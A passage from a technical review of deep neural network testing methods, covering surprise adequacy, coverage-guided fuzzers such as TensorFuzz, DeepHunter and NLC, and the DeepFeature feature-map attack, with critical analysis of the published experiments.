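With U = 1 and four bins, tests that score 0.20 and 0.40 cover two bins, or 50%. A third test that scores 0.45 adds no coverage because its bin is already covered, and one that scores 1.3 adds none because it is above U. High coverage shows that the tests range from familiar to strange, but not that they differ in kind. Two unrelated images can have the same score, as those with activations (0.9, 1.0) and (0.0, 1.9) do.

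The upper bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum. Without it, test sets could gain coverage from increasingly strange images, including invalid ones such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023) advises that a good test input should be "sufficiently, but not overtly, surprising".

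There is no fixed surprise score above which inputs become invalid. Kim and colleagues found that altered road images with higher surprise tended to be harder for people to make out. Ouyang and colleagues found that some of their highest-scoring digit images were unreadable to a person. Kim and colleagues chose the upper bounds for measuring coverage by hand in their 2018 experiments. The bound for the likelihood version was 2,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 5 for one of the driving models, so coverage figures from different models are not comparable.

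They also checked whether surprise coverage agrees with older coverage measures. Starting with the MNIST test images, they added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks, one set at a time. Distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%, so surprise coverage evidently responds more to such images. The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence, because adding tests can never lower any of them, so they could not have moved in opposite directions.

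### What the scores detect

The 2018 experiments used two driving models and classifiers with accuracies of 99.31% on MNIST and 82.27% on CIFAR-10. The classifiers were least accurate on the most surprising of the ordinary test images. *Surprise Adequacy-Guided Deep Neural Network Test Inputs Generation* (Guo, Tao and Huang, 2024) gives error counts for similar models on the 100 test images with the highest DSA in each dataset. A LeNet-5 got 42 wrong on MNIST (its ordinary error rate was 1.2%), another LeNet-5 got 55 wrong on Fashion-MNIST (11.2%), and a convolutional network got 46 wrong on CIFAR-10 (17.2%). These rates are far above what picking images at random would give, unlike the result for surprise in the NSS experiments, where every candidate was an altered image.

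Most of the evidence in the 2018 paper concerns adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images with each of five methods and used the surprise scores to tell the attacked images from the originals. The distance-based score, computed from all neurons, reached an AUC between 97.0% and 99.4% on MNIST and between 71.7% and 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Results for single layers varied much more, as these AUC figures for CIFAR-10 show.

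| Attack | LSA, first layer | LSA, last hidden layer | DSA, first layer | DSA, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.9% | 59.3% | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| BIM-A | 61.6% | 52.7% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
| BIM-B | 63.3% | 99.6% | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| JSMA | 76.9% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 90.5% |
| C&W | 74.0% | 62.2% | 79.1% | 94.5% |

For the distance version, the last hidden layer did better than the first against every attack, though a middle layer did better still against FGSM. For the likelihood version, no layer was reliably best. Against FGSM, it reached 93.3% with an early layer and only 59.3% with the last one, while BIM-B showed the reverse pattern. Against the C&W attack on MNIST, the likelihood scores gave an AUC of 99.6% with an earlier layer but 38.0% with the last hidden layer, which is worse than guessing. The attacked images were less surprising than the originals in that last layer,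 presumably because the attack had moved them well inside the wrong class.

A tester who does not know what kind of failure to expect therefore has no sure way to choose the layer. A high AUC for detecting attacks also does not show that surprise can be used to find mistakes on natural inputs, because an attack may change the activations in ways that an awkwardly written digit does not.

The last experiment used surprise to choose images for further training. Kim and colleagues drew 100 adversarial images either from the lowest quarter of the surprise range or from wider ranges, trained the model on them for five more rounds, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. In the best case they highlight, MNIST under the FGSM attack, accuracy was 15.6% after training on images from the lowest quarter and 27.7% after training on images from the full range. This is the 77.5% improvement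 in the paper's abstract. Across 23 combinations of model, attack and surprise measure, the full range gave the best result in 13, compared with about six expected by chance. But on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, the distance-based measure gave its best result with the lowest quarter. For the driving model, the full range never gave the best result, and the differences between ranges were tiny compared with the benefit of any retraining. On one set of images, the squared error fell from 0.42 to between 0.054 and 0.059 for every range.

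The Hyundai study is closer to the problem testers face. Its model assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface, and labelling an image means colouring in all these areas by hand. Kim and colleagues scored 2,186 test images for surprise and compared the scores with the overlap between the predicted and hand-drawn areas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. More surprising images tended to have worse predictions. With the Mahalanobis version, the rank correlation between surprise and overlap was −0.72 for road surface, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes.

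They then asked what would happen if the company accepted the model's answer for the least surprising half of the images and labelled only the rest. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an overlap below 0.5. This may not be good enough for uses that need a stricter threshold, which would count more of the skipped images as errors. The study did not compare surprise with the model's own probabilities, which would have taken less computation.

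Surprise was less useful for choosing which images to add to the training data. Adding 1,675 highly surprising images raised the average overlap for vehicle bodies from 0.383 to 0.433, but adding the same number of random images raised it to 0.425. With 5,025 images, random choice gave a slightly higher overlap, 0.442 against 0.439.

### Cost and variation between training runs

For each test input, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) searches the training vectors of the predicted class and then those of all the other classes. With 10,000 MNIST test images and 60,000 training images, this takes 600 million distance calculations. The amount of computation also limits which layers can be used. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, computed DSA from only the last one or two layers because the vectors from other layers were too long for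 their hardware.

Much of the delay came from the original program rather than the formula. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the program to handle many inputs at once, use several processor cores, and collect predictions and hidden values in a single run of the model. On a desktop computer, the distance version's time for the MNIST test set fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds. The likelihood version's time fell from 10 seconds to 4 on a laptop but did not improve on the desktop. These times exclude collecting the training vectors, which is done only once.

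Weiss and colleagues also tried using fewer training vectors. With a random third of them, the distance version's AUC for detecting adversarial images fell by less than 1%. The likelihood version needed about half of them to keep the drop that small. More elaborate ways of choosing the vectors, such as leaving out the most unusual ones first, were not clearly better than choosing at random. In their 2023 article, Kim and colleagues used as few as 10% of the vectors. The scores still correlated closely with those from the full training set, and computing them was about five times faster on average.

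An outside tester may not have the training data. In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo use a diffusion model as the reference instead. They tested this on models with deliberately introduced faults and report that the resulting scores rank inputs as effectively as scores based on the training data.

A less obvious problem is that training the same network twice gives different weights, because the starting weights and some other parts of training are random. Weiss and colleagues trained one MNIST network 100 times and measured how well surprise separated ordinary test images from two kinds of changed image.

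| Changed images | Version | Average AUC | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted, e.g. in contrast | DSA | 0.835 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted, e.g. in contrast | LSA | 0.779 | 0.037 |

For adversarial images, the AUC of the likelihood version (LSA) ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 solely because of randomness in training. An experiment on a single network could therefore make one method look better than another by luck. The bandwidth also affected the spread, although the common rules of thumb for setting it worked well. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA results over several trained networks.

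That advice suits researchers who compare methods, but it is less useful for testing one particular network, since another copy may make different mistakes. The experiment also did not examine whether individual images keep their rank from one network to the next. Two networks could have the same AUC and still rank different images highest, which would matter more to a tester with a budget for 100 labels.

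### Using surprise to generate tests

Surprise can also guide changes to an image. Guo, Tao and Huang built a generator called DeepSA, which alters an image in small steps, as DeepXplore does, but with surprise in its target. For an image x with predicted class c, it tries to increase

P(c₁) + P(c₂) + P(c₃) + P(c₄) − P(c) + λ · SA(x)

P(c) is the probability of the predicted class, c₁ to c₄ are the next four classes in order of probability, and SA is either the likelihood or the distance version of surprise. The probability terms push the image towards a different answer, and the last term pushes its activations away from the training data. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

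1. Estimate how much each neuron in the chosen layers contributes to the model's answers on the training data. A technique called layer-wise relevance propagation does this by passing the output probability backwards through the network and dividing it among the neurons according to their values and weights. Keep the most influential neurons and compute surprise from these alone.
2. Take the test images that the model classifies correctly, and select the most surprising ones in each class as seeds. The main experiments used 100 seeds.
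3. For each image, calculate the direction of change that most increases the target. Make five new images by moving in that direction by different random amounts.
4. Keep a new image for another round if its surprise has risen and it is still close to the image it came from. If the predicted class has changed, record the new image as a failure.
5. Repeat until no images are left.

Guo and colleagues compared DeepSA with DeepXplore and with DLFuzz, a tool that alters an image to raise both neuron coverage and the chance of a wrong answer. The table shows the number of failures from 100 seeds and, in brackets, the rise in surprise coverage, in percentage points, from adding the new images to the original test set. Both the DeepSA results and the coverage figures use the distance version.

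| Dataset and network | DeepSA | DLFuzz | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 885 (25.6) | 223 (15.8) | 76 (2.2) |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1,607 (7.7) | 239 (1.2) | 78 (0.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 472 (5.1) | 438 (3.5) | 179 (1.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2,039 (34.2) | 442 (7.7) | 64 (0.5) |

The method's gain in surprise coverage is to be expected, since it aims at surprise while its rivals aim at neuron coverage. The number of failures is more interesting, but it is unclear how much the surprise term contributed to it, because the probability terms alone would also drive images towards wrong answers, and Guo and colleagues did not run the method without the surprise term. The benefit of surprising seeds depends on which seeds they are compared with. With seeds picked by DeepGini, the same generator produced almost as many failures as with surprising seeds on three networks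 (869 on LeNet-4, 1,586 on LeNet-5 and 2,013 on Fashion-MNIST) and more on CIFAR-10 (664, compared with 472 for surprising seeds). RobOT, another method, picks seeds by the model's loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct label. With RobOT's seeds, the generator produced far fewer failures than with surprising seeds on the first three networks (486, 847 and 1,207) and slightly fewer on CIFAR-10 (439).

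With the likelihood version in the target, DeepSA found fewer failures on all four networks, for example 460 instead of 1,607 on LeNet-5. One possible reason is that the probability terms together always lie between −1 and 0.6, while likelihood scores can run into the thousands. With λ = 1, the search may therefore have increased surprise at the expense of changing the network's answer.

The counts may also overstate the number of distinct and genuine failures. The total of 2,039 came from 100 seeds, or about 20 per seed, and many of these are probably near-duplicates. The published pseudocode compares each new image with the one from the previous round, not with the seed, so small permitted changes can add up over several rounds. It would also record a failure when a round changes a wrong answer back to the correct one.

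Guo and colleagues did not ask people whether the seeds' labels were still correct for the new images. This check is especially important when the target rewards surprise, because the reward can keep pushing the search towards images that no longer belong to the task.

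## Comparing an input with the tests already run

Surprise measures every input against the same training vectors, so a tester who relies on it may label fifty images that are all strange in the same way. Comparing an input with earlier tests avoids this, because an input no longer counts as new if its activations resemble those of a test already run. Test generators use the comparison to decide which altered images to alter further, in a loop that comes from ordinary software testing.

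### A loop borrowed from ordinary software

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs until one makes it fail. Most random changes don't help find a failure, so fuzzers such as AFL, a popular tool for ordinary programs, use code coverage to guide the search.

1. Pick a seed from a pool of inputs.
2. Alter it at random.
3. Run the program and record which parts of the code it executes.
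4. If the program crashes, report the input as a failure.
5. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, add it to the pool.
6. Go back to step 1.

Step 5 lets the search build on partial success. Suppose a program checks the first four characters of a file one after another and crashes only if they match four particular capital letters. Guessing all four letters at once takes about 457,000 attempts on average. A fuzzer that changes one letter at a time and keeps every file that passes one more check needs about a thousand.

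Code coverage gives no such guidance for a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a network's program mostly multiplies matrices and applies a fixed function to each result. Its branches depend largely on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input, so the program executes nearly the same instructions for two very different pictures. Fuzzers for networks therefore look for new activations in step 5. In step 4, they look for a wrong answer or other unwanted output. An input can pass either check without passing the other.

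### TensorFuzz and the nearest earlier test

TensorFuzz stores an activation vector for every input in its pool. After altering an input, it finds the stored vector nearest to the altered input's activation vector, and adds the input to the pool if the straight-line distance between the two vectors exceeds a threshold L. The search is approximate to save time, so it may return a vector that is not the nearest and make the distance too large. This error can lead TensorFuzz to keep an input that is within L of a stored vector, but never to discard one that is farther away than L.

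Odena and Goodfellow chose distance between activations over neuron coverage because neuron coverage nears its maximum after too few inputs. They cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images activate nearly all the neurons of a digit classifier, after which hardly any input counts as new.

If L is close to zero, almost every altered image counts as new. If L is very large, the pool never grows, so every altered image stays one step away from an original seed. Between these extremes, the pool's maximum size rises steeply as L falls, because all its vectors must lie more than L apart. Halving L lets the pool hold roughly four times as many vectors with two neurons, and roughly a thousand times as many with ten.

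A distance threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) tried a coverage measure of this kind on a 50-layer ResNet. A threshold of 10 suited the CIFAR-10 version, but in the ImageNet version every input was more than 10 away from every other input, so they raised the threshold a hundredfold.

The choice of layer also determines which inputs count as new. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by comparing the final scores before softmax, or the layer just before them, and they leave the choice to trial and error. If the tool compares final scores, it treats two images with the same scores as the same input even when their hidden values differ, so the check is almost output-based. An earlier layer distinguishes such images, but its values also change when the picture shifts harmlessly.

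The TensorFuzz paper reports tests on three kinds of failure, the first of which was a numerical error. The test used an MNIST classifier trained to 98% accuracy with a deliberately unsafe loss calculation, which could produce "not a number" instead of a result. No MNIST image triggered the error. In each of ten runs, TensorFuzz found an image that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient-following search like DeepXplore's would have trouble here because there is no measure of how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

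The next experiment compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz added noise of at most 0.4 to each pixel and found disagreements for about 70% of the images it started from. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of alterations. Rounding changes the scores only slightly, so the models can disagree only on fragile decisions, where the top two classes almost tie.

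The last model was a small language model trained to continue Shakespeare's text one character at a time. TensorFuzz added, deleted or replaced characters in the opening text, then compared the model's hidden state after processing it with those from earlier tests. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one. Both methods made the model repeat words.

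These results favour the loop over random search, but the reason is less clear. Odena and Goodfellow describe their random search only briefly. If it always restarted from the original inputs, part of TensorFuzz's advantage may come from altering images several times in a row rather than from its choice of which images to keep.

### DeepHunter and new values for single neurons

TensorFuzz alters images only by adding noise. DeepHunter (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018), developed at the same time, uses eight alterations. It shifts, scales, shears or rotates an image at most once, because repeating these changes tends to ruin the picture. It can change contrast, brightness, blur and noise repeatedly, as long as either few pixels change or no pixel changes by much. It measures these changes from the original image, or from the original after that one shift, scaling, shear or rotation, so repeated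 small changes cannot add up to a large one.

If the model's prediction for an altered image differs from its correct prediction for the seed, DeepHunter reports a failure and does not alter that image again. It groups the other altered images into batches and returns a batch to the pool if that batch raises coverage. To avoid keeping images with nearly identical activations, it sorts each neuron's values into buckets and ignores values in buckets that earlier tests have reached.

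Xie and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures on seven networks, from LeNet-1 to a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table shows the average coverage over the networks and the total number of failures.

| Measure | What counts as new | Coverage before | Coverage after | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron exceeds the threshold for the first time | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
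| Multisection | A value in a new section of the neuron's training range | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | A value outside the training range, in a new region | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | A value above the training range, for a new neuron | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | A neuron is among its layer's k most active for the first time | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | A neuron is among its layer's k least active for the first time | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

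The search guided by multisection coverage raised that coverage by 47 percentage points but found far fewer failures than the bottom-k search, which raised its own measure by only 4. Points on different measures are not equivalent, but the table contains no evidence that large increases in coverage lead to finding many failures.

Neuron coverage did worst mainly because it did poorly on the deeper networks. On ResNet-20 it found no failures. After 24 batches, no altered image activated a new neuron, so the pool stopped growing. From then on, every image was a single mild alteration away from one the model already got right, which was rarely enough to change the answer. But on LeNet-4, neuron coverage found more failures than any other measure.

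This experiment had no unguided search for comparison. Xie, Chen and colleagues included one in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, using LeNet-4. In 2,000 rounds, the unguided search found 390 failures and the guided searches found between 1,124 and 2,096, with neuron coverage again the best. The rule for picking the next seed mattered just as much. With neuron coverage, favouring rarely used seeds found the 2,096 failures, and picking seeds at random found 2,030. TensorFuzz's rule, which favours the newest inputs, found only 680, presumably because it keeps returning to one family of images until they have little room left for further changes.

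Later fuzzers used a different search method or tested a different type of network. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) mentions DeepSmartFuzzer, which uses a tree search to plan a series of changes to an input, and TestRNN, which tests networks that process sequences.

### NLC and the spread of a whole layer

DeepHunter's measures record each neuron separately, although neurons in a layer often rise and fall together. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, measures how the outputs of a whole layer are spread over the test set. For a layer with m neurons, the value is

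(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and NLC is the sum over all layers. The covariance, cov(nᵢ, nⱼ), multiplies the two neurons' deviations from their means and averages the product over the tests. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance.

Yuan and colleagues want the measure to reflect four properties. Divergence is how widely each neuron's output varies, and correlation is how strongly neurons vary together. Shape is the direction and extent of the cloud the outputs form, and density is how crowded its different parts are. In their two-neuron illustration, the sum of the covariances was 13.2. A few outputs in a sparse area raised it to 13.4, even though both neurons had produced values in that range before. A new cluster raised it to 14.6, and more outputs in the crowded area left it unchanged.

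A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations ranged from 0 to 6 on the training data, and the two tests so far gave the vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3). The table shows whether a third test would count as new under each measure.

| Third test | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Multisection, six sections | Distance to nearest test, L = 1.5 | NLC, previously 1.00 |
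|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | No | Yes | 1.41, no | 0.67, no |
| (1, 3) | No | No | 2.00, yes | 0.67, no |
| (5, 5) | No | Yes | 2.83, yes | 2.67, yes |

NLC measures how neurons vary together, and the fuzzer keeps an input only if NLC rises. It would reject (1, 3), the only vector in which the neurons differ, because that vector weakens the correlation between them and so lowers NLC. It would keep (5, 5), which extends the existing pattern. NLC has the advantage of needing no threshold. It also needs only the running means and covariances, whereas TensorFuzz has to store every vector.

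Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage measures increase with the variety of the inputs or just with their number. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noisy copies of 100 of them. On the ResNet, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.15 percentage points with the full test set, by 2.52 with 10,000 noisy copies and by 4.54 with 100,000. NLC rose by 1.03, 0.05 and 0.47 respectively, so it increased most with the more varied full test set.

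The coverage-guided fuzzer started with a pool of 1,000 images. It repeatedly picked an image and tried up to 50 random alterations, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of artistic style, until one was valid and raised coverage. It then added the altered image to the pool. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the number of altered images that the ResNet got wrong, out of those the fuzzer kept.

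| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Distance threshold, as in TensorFuzz | 37 of 52 | 7,902 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

On ImageNet, the wrong answers covered 732 classes when NLC guided the search, compared with 595 when the search was unguided. The images from the NLC-guided search also scored as more natural on two automatic measures.

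The comparison with unguided search is not quite fair. Unguided search always accepted its first alteration, while the guided searches could try up to 50, so the guided searches may have run the model far more often for each image they kept. The published algorithm also leaves misclassified images in the pool, where their altered copies are likely to fail too, which raises the failure count. Like DeepSA, it compares each image only with the one it came from, so changes can build up. The naturalness scores do not measure whether an image still has its seed's label.

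### Running the loop on many inputs at once

Graphics processors can run a network on a hundred images almost as quickly as on one, but a traditional fuzzing loop handles one input at a time. TensorFuzz already runs the model on batches, though it updates coverage separately for each input. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a tool that runs the whole loop in batches. Each item in a batch is a specification, which consists of an image, the range within which each pixel may vary, and the requirement that the predicted class stays the same. The tool picks seeds, alters them, moves out-of-range pixel values back into range, runs the network, updates coverage and checks the predictions for all the items together.

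The tool uses plain neuron coverage as feedback, with a threshold of 0.1 on the absolute value of each activation. For a feature map, it uses the largest absolute value. An altered image gets 10 points if it activates a new neuron and 100 if it changes the predicted class. In either case, the tool adds the image to the pool, from which it picks seeds in proportion to their points.

Zhang and Sui compared the tool with their own one-at-a-time version. The batch version had 60 seconds for all of a network's specifications, while the one-at-a-time version had 60 seconds for each. The table shows the batch version that scales its steps separately for each pixel.

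| Dataset | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batch | Failures, one at a time | Failures, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The gain in speed is large, up to 40 times, but the failure counts need careful interpretation. The traffic-sign test had at most 45 specifications, so the tool reported over 1,600 failures for each one on average. At 417.9 inputs per second, testing three traffic-sign networks for 60 seconds each produces about 75,200 inputs, almost exactly the number of failures. The same calculation gives 62,900 inputs for CIFAR-100 and 25,800 for TinyImageNet, again close to the failure counts. Nearly every altered image apparently failed, which is plausible because the tool returns failures to the pool with a high score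 and then alters them again. The counts therefore mainly reflect how fast the tool can produce variants of known failures. DeepHunter avoids this by setting failures aside instead of returning them to the pool.

The batch version reported its first failure within 1.2 seconds. The other version took just over 60 seconds on each of the three datasets, which is almost exactly the time limit for one specification. The delay may therefore come from how the experiment ran or recorded the specifications rather than from a slow search.

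It is also unclear how much the coverage feedback helped. Half the time, on average, the tool alters images by following the gradient towards a wrong answer, which does not require coverage feedback, and Zhang and Sui did not test the tool without that feedback. On traffic signs, both versions reached 100% neuron coverage, yet one reported four times as many failures as the other. Zhang and Sui acknowledge that neuron coverage need not correlate with failures.

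### New activations far from any error

All these tools reward activations that earlier tests did not produce, but such activations may be far from any error. Suppose the model with the two neurons above answers A if their values sum to more than 4.1, and B otherwise. The vectors (2, 2) and (1, 3) both sum to 4, so a tiny change could flip the answer. The vector (5, 5) sums to 10, so its answer is the least likely to flip, yet it is the only one of the three that multisection coverage, distance and NLC all count as new.

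Yuan and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They added adversarial noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images without changing the ResNet's predictions. With one type of noise, these images covered 463 new bins of distance-based surprise, whereas all 10,000 ordinary test images covered 146. A fuzzer guided by that measure would have kept many of the noisy images, although the noise had caused no new mistakes.

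Novelty is a better guide when unusual activations cause the failure. The numerical error TensorFuzz found was probably an example, because an unsafe loss calculation typically fails when one class score is far above the rest. A search for scores far from all earlier ones then moves towards the error. But a model can misread a digit without any extreme activations, and the digit's activations may lie between those of two tests that the model got right.

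## Changing an input until its activations move away from, or towards, another input's

A fuzzer alters an image at random and then checks whether its activations are new. A tester with access to the model's gradients can instead calculate which pixel changes will move the activations in a chosen direction. DeepXplore and DeepSA search with gradients, but their objectives combine hidden activations with the final probabilities. A simpler objective uses only the distance between the altered image's activations and those of one other input. The tester can increase the distance from the seed image's activations, or reduce the distance to those of an image from another class.

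### Away from the seed

*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFeature, a tool that works with whole feature maps instead of single neurons. Its core is an attack that changes an image slightly to make one feature map's output as different as possible from its output on the original image.

1. Add a little random noise to x to make x′.
2. Run the model on both images and compute ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells of the map.
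3. Compute the gradient of this sum, which gives, for each pixel of x′, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the sum.
4. Change every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the sum.
5. Cut back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

The noise is needed because the sum and its gradient are both zero when the two images are identical. By default, α is 1/255 and ε is 4/255 of the full brightness range, so the change is very hard to see.

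The attack doesn't account for how the feature map affects the answer. In the earlier model with two inputs and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, 4·x₁ − 2), h₂ = max(0, 4·x₂ − 2), and the answer is A if h₁ exceeds h₂. In this example, the two neurons form one map, and each input can change by at most 0.05. The seed (0.75, 0.70) has hidden values of 1.0 and 0.8, so its answer is A. The search can end in four places, depending on whether the initial noise raised or lowered each input.

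| Input after the search | h₁, h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.75) | 1.2, 1.0 | A |
| (0.80, 0.65) | 1.2, 0.6 | A |
| (0.70, 0.65) | 0.8, 0.6 | A |
| (0.70, 0.75) | 0.8, 1.0 | B |

All four are equally far from the seed's hidden values, but only one has a different answer, so the attack succeeds by luck, one time in four. A real feature map has many cells, and a large change to it in most directions may well disrupt the later layers. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

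*FDA Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) points out that most attacks on neural networks optimise the final scores or probabilities, so their effect on the hidden layers is unclear.

### Two scores for a feature map

Huang and colleagues use the attack to find out which feature maps are vulnerable. A map's attack score is

1 − (correct answers on the attacked images ÷ correct answers on the original images)

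Their main example uses the six feature maps in the first layer of a LeNet-5 trained on SVHN. Three steps of the attack aimed at map 1 made the model lose 58.85% of its correct answers, while three steps aimed at map 3 made it lose 3.45%.

Because the attack score requires labels, Huang and colleagues also propose a vulnerability score that can be computed without them. It is the average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over many images, where x′ is a copy of x altered in an ordinary way, such as by rotation or blurring. It resembles neuron sensitivity, but it squares the differences and gives one score for the whole map. The table gives both scores for the six maps.

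| Feature map | Attack score, 3 steps | Attack score, 7 steps | Attack score, 20 steps | Vulnerability score (×10⁻⁴), weakest alterations | Vulnerability score (×10⁻⁴), strongest alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.85% | 68.73% | 67.72% | 4.88 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 35.15% | 44.09% | 43.07% | 1.89 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 3.45% | 3.72% | 3.91% | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | 48.26% | 60.98% | 62.81% | 2.39 | 35.2 |
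| 5 | 32.90% | 42.42% | 41.09% | 1.83 | 29.1 |
| 6 | 56.68% | 66.07% | 66.39% | 3.16 | 49.6 |

The attack score ranks the maps 1, 6, 4, 2, 5, 3 for every number of steps. The vulnerability score gives the same order at the two weakest of the four alteration strengths. Maps 2 and 5 swap places at the two stronger ones, but this matters little because their scores are close throughout. Huang and colleagues conclude that the label-free score can replace the attack score. The two scores agree well for this layer, but maps in different layers differ in size, and a raw sum of squares gives larger maps more weight.

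Map 3, which they call robust, may just be inactive. Its vulnerability score is almost 10,000 times smaller than map 1's. If its values were merely small, the attack would still work, because step 4 uses only the sign of the gradient. But if ReLU keeps most of the map at zero, the gradient is also zero, and x′ never moves beyond the random noise. This would explain why the attack score for map 3 hardly changes between 3 and 20 steps, and the 3.45% would be roughly the harm done by the noise alone.

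High scores are ambiguous too. Huang and colleagues advise developers to strengthen maps 1 and 6, but a map that carries useful information will also cause many errors when something disturbs it. The attack also changes pixels that all six maps receive, so an attack aimed at map 1 alters the other maps as well, and the errors may not come from map 1.

### DeepFeature as a selector and a fuzzer

To select tests, DeepFeature runs the model on each unlabelled candidate and an altered copy of it, and keeps the five feature maps with the highest vulnerability scores. It then ranks the candidates by the sum of their squared changes in those maps. Huang and colleagues tested DeepFeature on the same four datasets and eight dataset-network pairs as their NSS method. The rates for DeepGini and random selection are identical in the two papers, so the candidates were apparently the same too, and DeepFeature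 and NSS are directly comparable. The table shows the fault detection rate when each method selects 5% of the candidates.

| Dataset and network | DeepFeature | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 66.2% | 81.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 73.0% | 52.7% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 63.6% | 77.3% |
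| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 59.6% | 71.4% |

DeepFeature averages 70%, compared with 56% for DeepGini and 25% for random selection. The 49.32% gain in the paper's abstract is the best case. It matches DeepFeature's percentage-point lead over the best coverage-based method on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, although the text attributes it to MNIST with LeNet-1.

Huang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that feature maps reveal faults that single neurons miss, but NSS uses single neurons and did better in six of the eight cases. They also argue that DeepFeature finds more errors because it finds more types of error. However, random selection covered slightly more types than DeepFeature on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, where DeepFeature had its largest lead over DeepGini. The simplest explanation for both methods' success is that both compare hidden values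 before and after an alteration. DeepFeature's results are therefore open to the same doubts about altered candidates as NSS's results.

The benefit for retraining varied greatly. Adding 5% of the candidates to the training data raised the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by 7.17 points with DeepFeature, 2.12 with DeepGini and 1.50 with random selection. For ResNet-20 on Fashion-MNIST, the gains were 6.17, 6.13 and 6.08 points, respectively.

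DeepFeature's fuzzer runs the attack on each seed once for each of the most vulnerable maps, and keeps every image whose predicted class differs from the seed's label. In five minutes, it produced 41,196 misclassified images for LeNet-1 on MNIST. Of three other generators, ADAPT produced 771, DeepMutation++ 3,071 and DeepHyperion 2,315. Part of this gap comes from how the experiment counted failures. One seed can yield a failure for each map, and the published pseudocode does not exclude seeds that the model already misclassifies. This LeNet-1 misclassifies a tenth of the ordinary MNIST test images. The other generators could also spend up to a second on each seed, so they may have tried only a few hundred seeds.

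When Huang and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers of images from each tool, the gap was much smaller. LeNet-1 on MNIST reached 93.45% accuracy with DeepFeature's images and 92.88% with the best competitor's. A competitor did better than DeepFeature in two of the eight cases. One of these was SVHN with LeNet-5, where DeepHyperion's published accuracy of 96.77% is about nine points above the other three tools' and may be a misprint.

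The fuzzer's images almost certainly keep their seeds' labels, since no pixel changes by more than 4/255. But they are adversarial examples, which Huang and colleagues themselves consider unrepresentative of real data.

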